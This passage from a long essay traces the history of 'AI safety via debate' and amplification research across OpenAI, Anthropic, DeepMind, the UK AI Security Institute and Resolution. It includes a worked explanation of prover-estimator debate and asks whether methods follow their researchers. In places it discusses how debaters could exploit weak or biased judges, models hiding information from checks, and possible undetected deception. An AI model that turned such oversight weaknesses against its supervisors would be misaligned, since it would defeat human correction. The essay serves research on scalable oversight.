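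Neither study trained a model to debate, but Ansh Radhakrishnan, an Anthropic researcher who also advised on the second study, was doing so at about the same time. Khan and colleagues describe a progress report from autumn 2023 in which Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train debaters on QuALITY questions. The debates had no human judges and lasted a single turn, leaving no room for replies, which are most of the point of a debate. Even so, Anthropic had tried training models to debate, which the inventors of debate were working towards when they left OpenAI and which OpenAI appears never to have published.

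### How the researchers came to debate

None of the people who ran these experiments had worked on debate at OpenAI. Bowman was a language researcher who had helped create the QuALITY dataset.

Ethan Perez, who co-wrote both the sandwiching paper and the one on persuasive debaters, had been working on a similar idea since 2019, when he trained models to select sentences from a text that would convince a judge of a given answer. He then led the DeepMind project with Irving in which one copy of Gopher attacked another, and later joined Anthropic. Of the researchers discussed here, he is the closest to a direct link between Irving, one of debate's inventors, and Anthropic, though he was interested in the idea before they worked together.

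Akbir Khan, a doctoral student at University College London, thanked Barnes, Ngo and Nat McAleese for "many formative discussions over the years". Barnes had run the physics debates, and McAleese had worked with Irving on Sparrow. Two of Khan's co-authors, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, came through the training programme MATS. Irving, Christiano and Barnes all commented on a draft of the paper by Michael and colleagues, and Irving, Leike and William Saunders gave feedback on the sandwiching experiment. These acknowledgements show that researchers who had scattered across several organisations were still reading each other's work, though acknowledgements are a poor measure of influence, since people thank readers whose comments changed very little.

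There is much less sign that the people who had worked on debate at OpenAI continued that work at Anthropic. Amodei, Askell and Olah are listed as authors on the sandwiching paper, but its list of contributions shows that this was because they had helped to develop the company's models or the systems for running them. Bowman led the project, and two of Anthropic's co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Ben Mann, oversaw it. Neither debate paper lists Amodei, Askell or Olah as an author. Amodei may have made it easier to get support for debate at Anthropic, since he already knew the idea, but nothing in the papers shows that he did.

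Anthropic clearly provided jobs and money. It employed Bowman, Perez, Radhakrishnan and Kshitij Sachan, who worked on the software for the persuasion experiments, and it helped to fund those experiments. The company supported work on debate mainly by hiring people who had come across the idea elsewhere.

### Leike's arrival and the work since

Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, after OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up. All the experiments described above had come out by then, so his arrival cannot have been the reason for them. He already knew the people and the subject, having commented on debate in 2018 and on the sandwiching paper in 2022.

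He brought most of his OpenAI agenda with him, and debate had become a small part of it. The agenda also included weak-to-strong generalization, so his arrival probably helped Amodei's side of the old argument as much as Irving's.

By 2026 Irving thought that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all relying on roughly the same mix of methods, as he told 80,000 Hours. They train a model to have a good character, use models to help supervise the training of models, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thought the companies differed most in how they train character. OpenAI gives its models many rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. Anthropic's constitution had become more of an explanation of good character, with a few absolute rules (five when he last read it), and Anthropic relies more on the model's own understanding of right and wrong.

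Character matters to oversight here because the model increasingly supervises itself. Irving imagined a perfectly good superintelligent model travelling back in time to supervise the training of all its predecessors. Today's methods might then work unchanged. But the weaker models come first, and each has to help train something more capable than itself. If the early models are good enough, each may bring the next closer to good behaviour, but if they are slightly off, or the training method is wrong, the errors may grow instead. Irving did not think anyone knew which would happen.

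He also believed that since OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, companies have trained models on tasks with no checkable answer by asking a model to judge the result. He had not worked at one of them during that period and said he couldn't be certain. If he is right, the AI feedback that Bai and colleagues tried on harmful requests is now used on much harder questions, where people can't easily tell whether the judge is any good. Irving expected this approach to fail eventually, and thought constitutional AI could run into obfuscated arguments just as debate had.

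In debates between models, he said, accuracy still decays after a couple of exchanges, whereas people can argue for hours and make dozens of points. That limits what short debates can show about the way much stronger systems would argue. He also worried about training too hard against a weak judge. A Go program trained only to beat one weak opponent picks up bad habits and then loses badly to a strong one. Khan and colleagues found the opposite, that debaters who were better at winning also left the judge better informed. But they had only picked the best of at most 16 drafts, which gives debaters far less opportunity to exploit a judge's weaknesses than months of training against that judge would.

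## The UK AI Security Institute and Resolution, 2024–2026

Irving joined the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2024, mainly to work on policy. He told 80,000 Hours that governments will have to help coordinate AI companies, and that some of the people advising governments need to work inside them. He also found that other governments paid more attention to research by independent groups such as METR when the institute presented that research alongside its own. Irving became the institute's chief scientist and kept working on debate, though it is not an obvious project for a government body.

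### A safety case based on debate

The institute's alignment team published its research agenda on 7 May 2025, and Irving and various colleagues published five more posts over the next seven weeks. Three had debate in their titles. The other two were about problems that also affect debate: people who make the same mistake whenever they judge a certain kind of claim, and models that hide information in choices nobody checks.

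One of the posts, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, gave the team's theoretical work a practical goal. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The plan was to further train an existing language model through debate, under rules that meet the conditions of the theory. Theorems would support the claim that honesty wins under those rules, and experiments the claim that the trained model plays well. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving and his co-authors acknowledge that the sketch still has many gaps.

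### The Alignment Project

The institute also funded alignment research by others through the Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025 (UK AISI, *How to apply*) with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. This was a large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

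According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and chose 60. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic had been a backer from the start. OpenAI, which had stopped running debates between people years earlier, was now helping to pay for a programme run by the inventor of debate and his colleagues.

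Until then, debate had spread mostly through people who changed jobs or commented on each other's drafts. A grant programme can reach people who have never worked with Irving or anyone close to him. The team described open problems in terms psychologists and economists could follow, and researchers proposed work using methods from their own fields. The institute's staff helped shortlisted applicants refine their plans. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could also get computing power and regular advice from an expert in the field. One of Irving's launch posts listed research areas in cognitive science, six years after he and Askell had asked social scientists for help with debate.

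Grants also reach people who would be hard to hire. Irving said the institute recruited talented junior researchers much more easily than senior ones. The fund supported economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying economic theories of rules, incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They would probably not have given up their professorships to join the institute.

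But most of the money probably went to other subjects. The fund covered any project that might stop AI systems from attempting dangerous actions or from carrying them out (UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*). UK AISI's announcement described three of the 60 projects in detail, and none of them is strictly debate. The closest is by LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system where one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another project, at Stanford, aims to make the results of training more predictable.

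### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Irving, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras published the team's main result on debate, prover-estimator debate. It addresses obfuscated arguments, which doubly-efficient debate could avoid only by giving up the advantage of following a single path through an argument. Prover-estimator debate keeps the single path. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, has the easier job of saying how likely each part is to be true rather than finding the false one.

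Suppose that Alice has written a program with 16 functions and claims that it works. In fact one function has a bug. Both debaters can tell from the program's behaviour that something is wrong, but neither has any idea which function is to blame. Under the old rules Bob would have to guess, and he would be right 1 time in 16. Under the new rules, the debate goes like this:

1. Bob says there is a 0% chance that the program works.
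2. Alice divides the program into four modules and claims that each one works. Bob gives each a 75% chance, and adds that exactly one of the four is faulty.
3. Alice picks a module and says that 75% is too low. She divides the module into four functions, and Bob gives each a 93.75% chance of working. This fits his earlier answer, since he thinks there is a 25% chance that one of the four is faulty.
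4. Alice picks a function and says that 93.75% is too low. A person checks that function.

The function works 15 times out of 16, and Alice gains the amount by which Bob was too low, 1 − 0.9375 = 0.0625. One time in 16 it contains the bug, and she loses 0.9375. Her average gain is therefore

(15/16 × 0.0625) − (1/16 × 0.9375) = 0.

Alice can profit only by finding one of Bob's numbers that is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. She can't do that reliably if she doesn't know where the bug is.

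Under the full rules, Alice can earn rewards at three points, and Bob loses whatever she gains. At the start, she gets a small reward that depends on how much Bob agrees with her answer. In each later round, she can gain if Bob's probabilities for the parts don't fit his earlier probability for the whole. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces Bob's estimates. The stakes rise each round, so catching Bob in a lie late in the debate makes up for anything Alice lost before.

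#### The theorem

The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times Alice splits a claim, and let ρ (rho) measure how strongly the conclusion depends on small errors in the resulting subclaims.

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough for the chosen ρ, she can get an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest. This holds on nearly all questions, even if Bob has unlimited computing power.
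- Whatever Alice does, some Bob with only moderately more computing power than hers can hold her average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can reduce by computing more.

With two splits and ρ = 4, an honest Alice averages at least 1/64. If she is right on only half of the questions, a good enough Bob limits her average to 1/128 plus the margin. Training that raises her payoff should therefore make her answer correctly more often. A developer could also use her average payoff as evidence that training had worked, which is the kind of evidence a safety case needs, but the figure means little unless Bob also plays well.

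The second part does not require Alice's argument to be stable. If her argument is too unstable for the rules, she loses even when she is right, so the rules err on the side of rejecting good arguments.

The proof constructs Bob by starting from equal probabilities and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. A limited number of corrections is enough, so Bob is fairly small. But nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because each correction requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a good Bob exists but does not establish whether training would find him.

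#### Stability

An argument is ρ-stable if, for any small ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose that 400 out of 600 studies do. If 100 of the 400, picked at random, were flawed, the majority would disappear. Each of the 400 would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly fail, so ρ is 4.

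Now suppose Alice claims that all 400 favourable studies are sound. If one study, picked at random, is flawed, each study has only a 0.25% chance of being wrong, but the claim is certain to be false. For this claim, ρ is 400.

The program in the earlier example has the same weakness, because every function has to work. If the program had no bug, a dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities as before, and Alice would gain only 0.0625 each time. With 1,000 functions, she would gain about 0.001. She does better with overlapping evidence, such as a large set of tests that would still be convincing if a few were unreliable.

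Stability also determines how much work prover-estimator debate saves. If Alice makes q subclaims in each round, a simple recursive debate in which Bob picks at random may need about q^d debates to catch one flaw, while prover-estimator debate needs about ρ^d. With ten subclaims, five rounds and ρ = 4, that is roughly 1,000 debates instead of 100,000. But the proof's limit on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims and multiplies by eight with each extra one. Alice therefore can't make her argument stable just by adding evidence in one round and still keep the proof's guarantee.

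The original version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each part given the parts before it, and the proof did not work. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three researchers at American universities, found the mistake and fixed it by using the overall probability of each part. The published theorem had drawn them to the work, and they are now co-authors without having had to change employers. Grants from other sources supported Li and Xun.

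### What the new rules leave unsolved

Barnes, who had run into obfuscated arguments in 2019, was impressed by the mathematics in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) but did not think it should change many minds about how serious the problem is. In the comments under the paper, she argued that it had always been possible to stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting good arguments that look similar. She did not think the new rules did this for her 2020 examples.

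A mathematical proof is unstable because every step has to be right, so the rules treat it like an obfuscated argument. Yet a mathematician may be able to tell quickly whether a step is suspicious. Barnes wanted rules that could detect when debaters have this kind of knowledge. She was commenting on the 2025 version, but the corrected theorem has the same limit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors suggest using a program such as Lean to check the mathematical parts of an argument and debate to assess looser evidence.

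Pfau disagreed with Barnes about how much the result should matter. He thought it would teach most people who knew about obfuscated arguments something important, that such arguments threaten debate's usefulness but not its safety. Both can be right, because a judge that never accepts a false argument improves on the situation in 2020, but a laboratory won't use that judge if it also rejects too many true ones.

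Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is stronger, the guarantee no longer holds. In the example, if Alice secretly knew which function had the bug, she could pick it and say that Bob's 93.75% was too high. She would make a large profit even though her claim that the program works was false.

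The theorem also assumes the person's judgments are correct. Charlie Steiner, a reader, asked about judges who rate gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Irving called this a big issue. As an example, he noted that many organisations plan to use these methods to oversee AI systems that do safety research, and that people like to believe a new safety scheme will work.

Barnes and Irving agreed that debate needed better experiments. Irving thought the experiments run since Barnes's 2020 post had been too small to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-informed judges who spend substantial time on each debate and almost always reach the right answer, much as her own group had required in 2019. Studies designed to detect a small average improvement need many debates, so each debate gets little effort and stays shallow. Pfau suggested debates about whether a textbook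 uses one theorem to prove another, in which only the debaters can read the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural.

### An attempt to train the debaters

*When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou (2026) at Harvard, seems to be the only published experiment on prover-estimator debate. They used small open models (one to eight billion parameters) and the QuALITY questions. Alice and Bob began as copies of the same model, and a much stronger language model replaced the human judge.

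Guan and Hou trained Bob to give accurate probabilities after every batch of debates, and trained Alice by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch. Neither learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% and his estimates were often close to 50%, even though he could read the story. Alice's average payoff stayed negative or near zero, and she behaved almost the same as the original model. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim she was supposed to split.

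Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because a game can have an honest equilibrium that ordinary training never reaches. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the models were too weak to split a question sensibly. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training, and the debates had to be short. Guan and Hou also had no test for obfuscated arguments, the problem the method was designed to address, so their results show how hard it is to set up but give almost no evidence about whether it would solve that problem.

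### From Sequent to Resolution

Irving left the institute in 2026 for family reasons. His partner was better off back in the United States, and he said that London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the only places where he could do his work. Clark reported in *Import AI 461* that Irving and several colleagues had launched a non-profit called Sequent in Berkeley in June. Two weeks later the non-profit announced that it had changed its name to Resolution, because a friend and former colleague had just started a company called Sequent.

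Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came with Irving from the institute's alignment team. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that approaches alignment through singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to do this work. More researchers from both groups joined them.

Resolution aims to find reasons for confidence in an AI system before anyone trains it, instead of fixing problems as they appear. It expects any one line of research to fail, so it planned several from the start:

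| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Theory and experiments on amplification, debate and related methods |
| Learning theory | How networks learn and what they generalize |
| Heuristic arguments | What models know, and how likely rare behaviour is |
| Game theory | Incentives, and how rational agents behave |
| Personas | Traits that go together in a model's behaviour |

Debate and iterated amplification, OpenAI's two methods from 2018, share one of the five areas on the list. Heuristic arguments, ARC's later line of work, have their own area. Irving later gave 80,000 Hours a slightly different list, which included philosophy.

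The founders expect the areas to help each other. They point out that debate is useless if safe equilibria exist but practical training can't reach them, the same gap Guan and Hou described. Learning theory might show which equilibria training reaches.

Irving's favourite combination was scalable oversight, learning theory and personas. Research on personas has found, for example, that a model trained to write insecure code may also start praising dictators, and that good behaviour learned in training can spread in the same way. Irving still trusted such generalization less than Amodei did, but he now wanted to understand when it happens and use it.

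Resolution also plans to automate much of its research. Irving said that the institute's alignment team had bet on bringing more people into the field, and that at Resolution he was betting more on machines. Theory suits automation because a program can check a proof, whereas an experiment can succeed for the wrong reasons. The founders admit that choosing which theorems to prove takes judgement that models still lack, and that mistakes of judgement are hard to catch. The first prover-estimator paper illustrates the risk, since its flaw lay partly in a definition.

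#### Why not join a laboratory?

The founders chose not to join an AI company, although doing so would have given them access to the most advanced models, good security and a view of how the company trains them. They said they want to be free to speak loudly if they find that alignment is harder than people hope. They also think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to a few approaches, almost all experimental, and that urgent work there tends to crowd out everything else.

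Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thought many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or non-profits, because each company already has a lot of people doing similar work and one more adds less. He believed the companies neglect theory because experiments have worked well for them for so long. The founders still want to work with the companies and will depend on them, since an algorithm that works in a toy setting has no effect until a company tries it on a large model.

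#### The money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted Resolution $160 million. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, and Resolution hopes to raise more elsewhere once it has shown that automated research works.

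The grant is far larger than the £27 million that the Alignment Project divided among 60 projects. The Alignment Project paid people to study alignment where they already were, whereas Resolution wants to bring the strongest researchers together, most of them in one building. Resolution can pass on a small part of its grant to others. Its founders acknowledged that they might take experienced people away from smaller groups and that they had no plans to train beginners.

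None of the money is reserved for debate. Its share will depend on the research directors, who report to Irving but have a good deal of freedom. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution was approaching 30 staff within a couple of months of its launch. Resolution has not yet published an experiment on debate. The corrected prover-estimator paper of July 2026 lists Resolution as Irving's affiliation but notes that he did the work at the AI Security Institute.

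At a conference in August, Irving defended scalable oversight against Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence. gustaf (2026) records in *Transcript* that Yudkowsky thought no institution like today's could align a superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

### The institute without Irving

The institute lost its chief scientist and part of its alignment team within a few months. It had planned to take new applications to the Alignment Project in the summer of 2026. By August it said on its website that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Some of the people who had run the fund were now at Resolution, which may explain the change, but a tighter budget or the time needed to manage 60 projects could also explain it.

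When 80,000 Hours asked Irving what the institute should do in the coming years, he talked about testing models for dangerous abilities, strengthening safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and advising governments. He didn't mention debate. The first 60 grants don't depend on him, and any debate research they fund can continue while the institute turns to other work.

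## Did the work follow the people?

Irving worked on debate at OpenAI, then DeepMind, then the UK AI Security Institute, and each published new work on debate while he was there. His career suggests the rule that a method survives where its researchers go. Christiano's career suggests the opposite, since he originated amplification and then founded an organisation that did almost nothing with it. Because the two careers point to different conclusions, it helps to decide in advance what evidence would count against the rule.

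If the rule is right, three things should be true of debate and amplification:

- New work on a method appears at an organisation after people who worked on it at OpenAI arrive there.
- The work fades after those people leave.
- Little or no work appears at places that none of them joined.

Only published work on debate or amplification itself counts.

| Organisation | What should have happened | What happened | Fit |
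|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Work fades after Christiano leaves in January 2021 | Book summaries in 2021, a test of two-step debate in 2022, a relative of debate in 2024 | Fair |
| DeepMind | Debate appears after Irving arrives and fades after he leaves in late 2023 | A theorem in November 2023, then a large experiment without him in July 2024 | Half |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Christiano brings amplification | A long argument about what amplification can't do | Poor |
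| Anthropic | Amodei and Askell bring debate | Debate experiments from 2023, run by other people | Right result, wrong people |
| UK AI Security Institute | Debate appears after Irving arrives in 2024 | A new form of debate in 2025 | Good |

The institute is the only one of the five that fits the rule well, and Irving left it too recently to tell whether debate will fade there. OpenAI fits loosely. Work on the two methods dwindled there, but over more than three years, and the rule includes no timescale.

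ARC is the worst fit for the idea that the work followed the people. Christiano ran it and chose its staff, so no manager or product plan kept him from working on amplification. He had come to think that another problem mattered more. In a footnote to *What just happened?*, Ngo allows that something important in Christiano's work on heuristic arguments may have grown out of amplification, but by default Ngo counts that work as a different line of research.

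Google DeepMind published the large experiment about half a year after Irving left, though some of the work may have begun before he left. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had worked with Irving, was still there. But if the rule extends to anyone who has worked with one of the original researchers, hardly any result could count against it, because so many people in this small field have worked together.

The rule also fits poorly outside the five organisations. Ought was testing task decomposition by 2018, while the inventors of amplification were still at OpenAI. Bowman's group at New York University tried debate in 2022, although nobody from OpenAI's debate project had joined the group.

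Interpretability research, by comparison, did follow its leader. Most of it stopped at OpenAI when Olah left, and he led a new team at Anthropic. Ngo, who is critical of most of what the company calls alignment research, praises that team's early work as valuable science.

Olah wanted to continue the same work, whereas Amodei was starting a company with a much broader purpose and Christiano had turned to a different problem. It would be more accurate, though close to a truism, to say that a method goes with researchers who still want to work on it. That describes Irving, Olah and Christiano correctly.

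### Who wrote the papers

Another way to test this is to look at authors instead of employers. The fifteen works below are a selection of the main research on debate and amplification from 2018 to 2026. "Took part" means at least one author worked on either method at OpenAI before 2021, or helped with that work from outside. "Worked with" means no author did, but at least one had shared a project or paper with someone who had.

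| Work | Year | Link to OpenAI's early work | Through whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI safety via debate* | 2018 | Took part | All three authors |
| *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* | 2018 | Took part | All three authors |
| *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* | 2019 | None known | |
| *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* | 2020 | Took part | William Saunders |
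| *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* | 2020 | Took part | Barnes and Christiano |
| *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* | 2020 | Took part | Barnes and Christiano |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 2021 | Took part | Christiano and Ouyang |
| *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* | 2022 | Took part | Ouyang and Saunders |
| *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* | 2023 | Took part | Irving |
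| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | 2023 | Worked with | Bowman, with Amodei and Askell |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | 2024 | Worked with | Perez, with Irving |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | 2024 | Worked with | Brown-Cohen, with Irving |
| *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* | 2024 | Worked with | Leike, with Christiano |
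| *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | 2025 | Took part | Irving |
| *When Debate Fails* | 2026 | None known | |

Nine of the fifteen papers have an author who took part in OpenAI's early work, four have an author who had worked with someone who did, and two have no known link. This seems to strongly support the idea that the work followed the people.

The evidence that the work followed the people is weaker than it first appears. Six of the fifteen works date from before 2021, when most of the people concerned were still at OpenAI, so they aren't evidence of what happened after the departures. Of the nine later works, four have an author who took part in the original work, four have an author who had worked with such a person, and one has no known link. Two of the first four, the book summaries and the critiques, came from OpenAI itself. The other two are the theorems on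 doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate, both co-written by Irving. He is therefore the only person on the list who left OpenAI and published new work on either method from a new employer.

Some of the other links are weak, and a shared project doesn't show that one person gave the other the idea. Bowman's only link to Amodei and Askell is the sandwiching paper, which used models and systems they had helped build. A stricter rule would move Bowman's debate study to the group with no known link, making the totals nine, three and three. Perez worked closely with Irving at DeepMind but had already been interested in the idea before then.

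Only three of the fifteen works on the list are about amplification or task decomposition, and the latest of those is from 2021. The other twelve are about debate or closely related methods.

It is hard to remove bias from a hand-picked list because people tend to find papers by following researchers they already know. They are more likely to miss papers by strangers, which would count most against the rule. A better test would start with every paper that cites the two 2018 papers and have someone who couldn't see the authors' names decide which count as new work.

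Even a complete list would need to be compared with lists for other methods. By 2023 a large share of the people working on supervising advanced AI had co-written a paper with someone from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, so thirteen linked papers out of fifteen might be a high figure or might be typical of any method in the field.

Publications also leave out much of what companies do. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote in the comments under *What just happened?* that he now publishes less than he used to. Some of his work applies obvious techniques to problems specific to Anthropic's training, and publishing some of it would reveal how that training works. Some makes the models more commercially valuable, and he would have to argue with colleagues to publish it. A count of papers therefore probably understates oversight research at companies, especially in the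 last two years, though Marks didn't mention debate.

### What else could explain it

A rival explanation is that debate research hit a technical obstacle, obfuscated arguments, at the end of 2020, and would have hit it wherever the researchers worked. This is a better explanation than a change of employer for why Barnes and Christiano turned to other problems. They knew the obstacle better than anyone, and both changed topics within about a year of describing it. Later researchers made progress partly by avoiding it, using easier questions or extra assumptions. But Irving also knew about the obstacle, and he kept working on debate.

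The methods may also have had to wait for better models. Both Amodei and Irving thought so at the time. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". Irving recalled that his colleagues struggled for a while to make language models follow instructions, then decided to make the models stronger. Ngo quotes them both but distrusts such arguments.

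The dates still favour this explanation. Between late 2023 and mid-2024, researchers at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind and in the loose group around New York University and Anthropic all published experiments in which language models argued for right and wrong answers before a judge. The important job moves had happened years earlier. All of these groups now had access to much more capable models, and even GPT-4 debated poorly in the first of the studies.

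Weak models don't fully explain why work on debate lapsed, because OpenAI also stopped running debates between people, which need no language model. There is no sign that DeepMind took these up. Stronger models also don't explain which organisations returned to debate, since OpenAI had GPT-4 before anyone else and never published a full debate with it.

Managers' decisions are harder to assess because, at OpenAI, they were difficult to separate from the choice of people. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton thought that the leaders controlled staff and resources but left research directions largely to the researchers. He also expected the leaders to welcome any sufficiently talented researcher who wanted to lead a new alignment effort.

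If he was right, nobody needed to cancel debate, because the team's plans moved towards Leike's own method when Leike replaced Christiano. This could be explained by people moving, since the work changed when the manager did, or equally well by a decision, since somebody at OpenAI chose Leike. Counting papers can't distinguish between these explanations.

There is no public case of a manager refusing a researcher's request to work on debate, or of a manager ordering work on debate and recruiting people to do it, though either would be clearer evidence. Hilton's account is weaker evidence than when he wrote it, because he has since disowned many of the post's opinions without saying which. By the time OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in 2024, control over computing power seems to have mattered a good deal, however free the researchers were to choose their topics.

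Funders mattered less to whether debate survived, at least at first. Anthropic helped pay for the work on persuasive debaters, but the Alignment Project opened in 2025 and Resolution got its grant in 2026, after most of the debate experiments had come out. Both of these large sources of funding came after Irving had chosen what to work on, and neither included money set aside for debate. They may determine how much more debate research is done, but they came too late to have kept it going from 2021 to 2024.

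Decisions not to fund something are harder to see. Jan Kulveit, of the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, described one example in the comments under *What just happened?*. In early 2023 his group saw several ways to get more out of language models, chose not to publish them because they would speed up AI, and went on with theory. It then had trouble raising money and keeping staff until 2026. Someone continuing the theory of amplification outside a large company might have had the same trouble, though there is no record of anyone trying.

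The obstacle and the weak models together explain most of the timing, both why debate went quiet after 2020 and why several groups took it up at about the same time. They do less to explain why the main theoretical results came first from DeepMind and then from a British government institute. Irving's career is by far the best explanation for that.

### The next step after RLHF

Ngo objects that the step after RLHF "never came." If he is right, it matters little where debate survived as a research topic, because no company has come to rely on it to supervise its models.

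Ngo thinks that Anthropic replaced this work by handing more and more of the checking to AI systems themselves, rather than designing principled ways for people to verify what those systems do. It began with Constitutional AI, then used models to write tests, attack other models and help people answer questions. Ngo suspects that Anthropic now uses such help so widely that it can't reliably tell whether even its current models are deceiving it. This is his impression, and he gives no measurements.

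The published work on debate is a partial answer to Ngo, since the experiments with persuasive debaters, Google DeepMind's tests and prover-estimator debate were all attempts at a next step. He grants that debate is the only approach to scalable oversight with substantial theoretical results. He hadn't yet tried to evaluate Irving's use of complexity theory, but nothing he had seen of it struck him as a significant insight. Cross-examination came closest, so the best idea in the subject, in his view, dates from the physics debates at OpenAI, before the departures.

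He also knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight inside OpenAI, and writes that neither went very far. He doesn't name either attempt.

Marks defended the decision to begin with RLHF, arguing that researchers needed a simpler method to compare debate against. Without one, if debate had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debate itself had helped or whether all the benefit came from the human judgements used in training. Ngo replied that asking only whether a method works yields very little information, and that there is a great deal to learn from studying debate for its own sake.

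Marks's argument is a good reason to do RLHF first, but OpenAI had a well-tested version of RLHF by 2020, so the comparison he describes could have come next. The closest test was the two-step one by Saunders and colleagues, which used one easy task. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have published the same comparison on a hard task.

Ngo's objection is therefore strongest when applied to what companies use, though a company that publishes little could be using debate without outsiders knowing. The objection also fits amplification, where new work on the method itself seems to have stopped in 2021. It is too strong as a description of research on debate.

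### Lasers and life scientists

Two studies, from sociology and economics, of how far research depends on particular people are relevant to OpenAI's departures. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five in North America.

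The laser was fairly small and inexpensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build one using written sources alone, but none had succeeded. One group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

Collins explained one common mistake decades later, in a *Physics Today* Q&A. The laser needed a very short connection between the top electrode and a capacitor, which stores electric charge. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Those with only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work.

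Even people who had a working laser didn't always know what made it work. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. A third filed them roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, both with complete success.

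So the physicists needed contact with each other but seldom needed to change jobs. Of the twelve main transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped, only four involved somebody moving for a long period. The others depended on visits and telephone calls.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a subject when one of its leaders dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as senior author in the last five years of life, an algorithm found the articles closest to it in subject, which gave 3,076 small subfields. The researchers matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive, and compared how the number of articles changed after the death.

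Former co-authors of the dead scientist published less in the subfield, while everyone else published markedly more. The increase averaged 8.6% in an earlier version of the paper by Azoulay and colleagues. Newcomers to the subfield wrote many of the new articles. These articles drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the scientists who died. Those scientists don't seem to have kept rivals out by controlling grants or journals. But fewer newcomers arrived where close collaborators still had influence over funding or publication.

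The two studies suggest different conclusions about a departure because they measure different things. Collins followed a skill into particular laboratories, so losing someone with that skill looks like a serious setback. Azoulay and colleagues counted articles on a subject wherever people wrote them, and a subject can gain from newcomers even while the old group declines.

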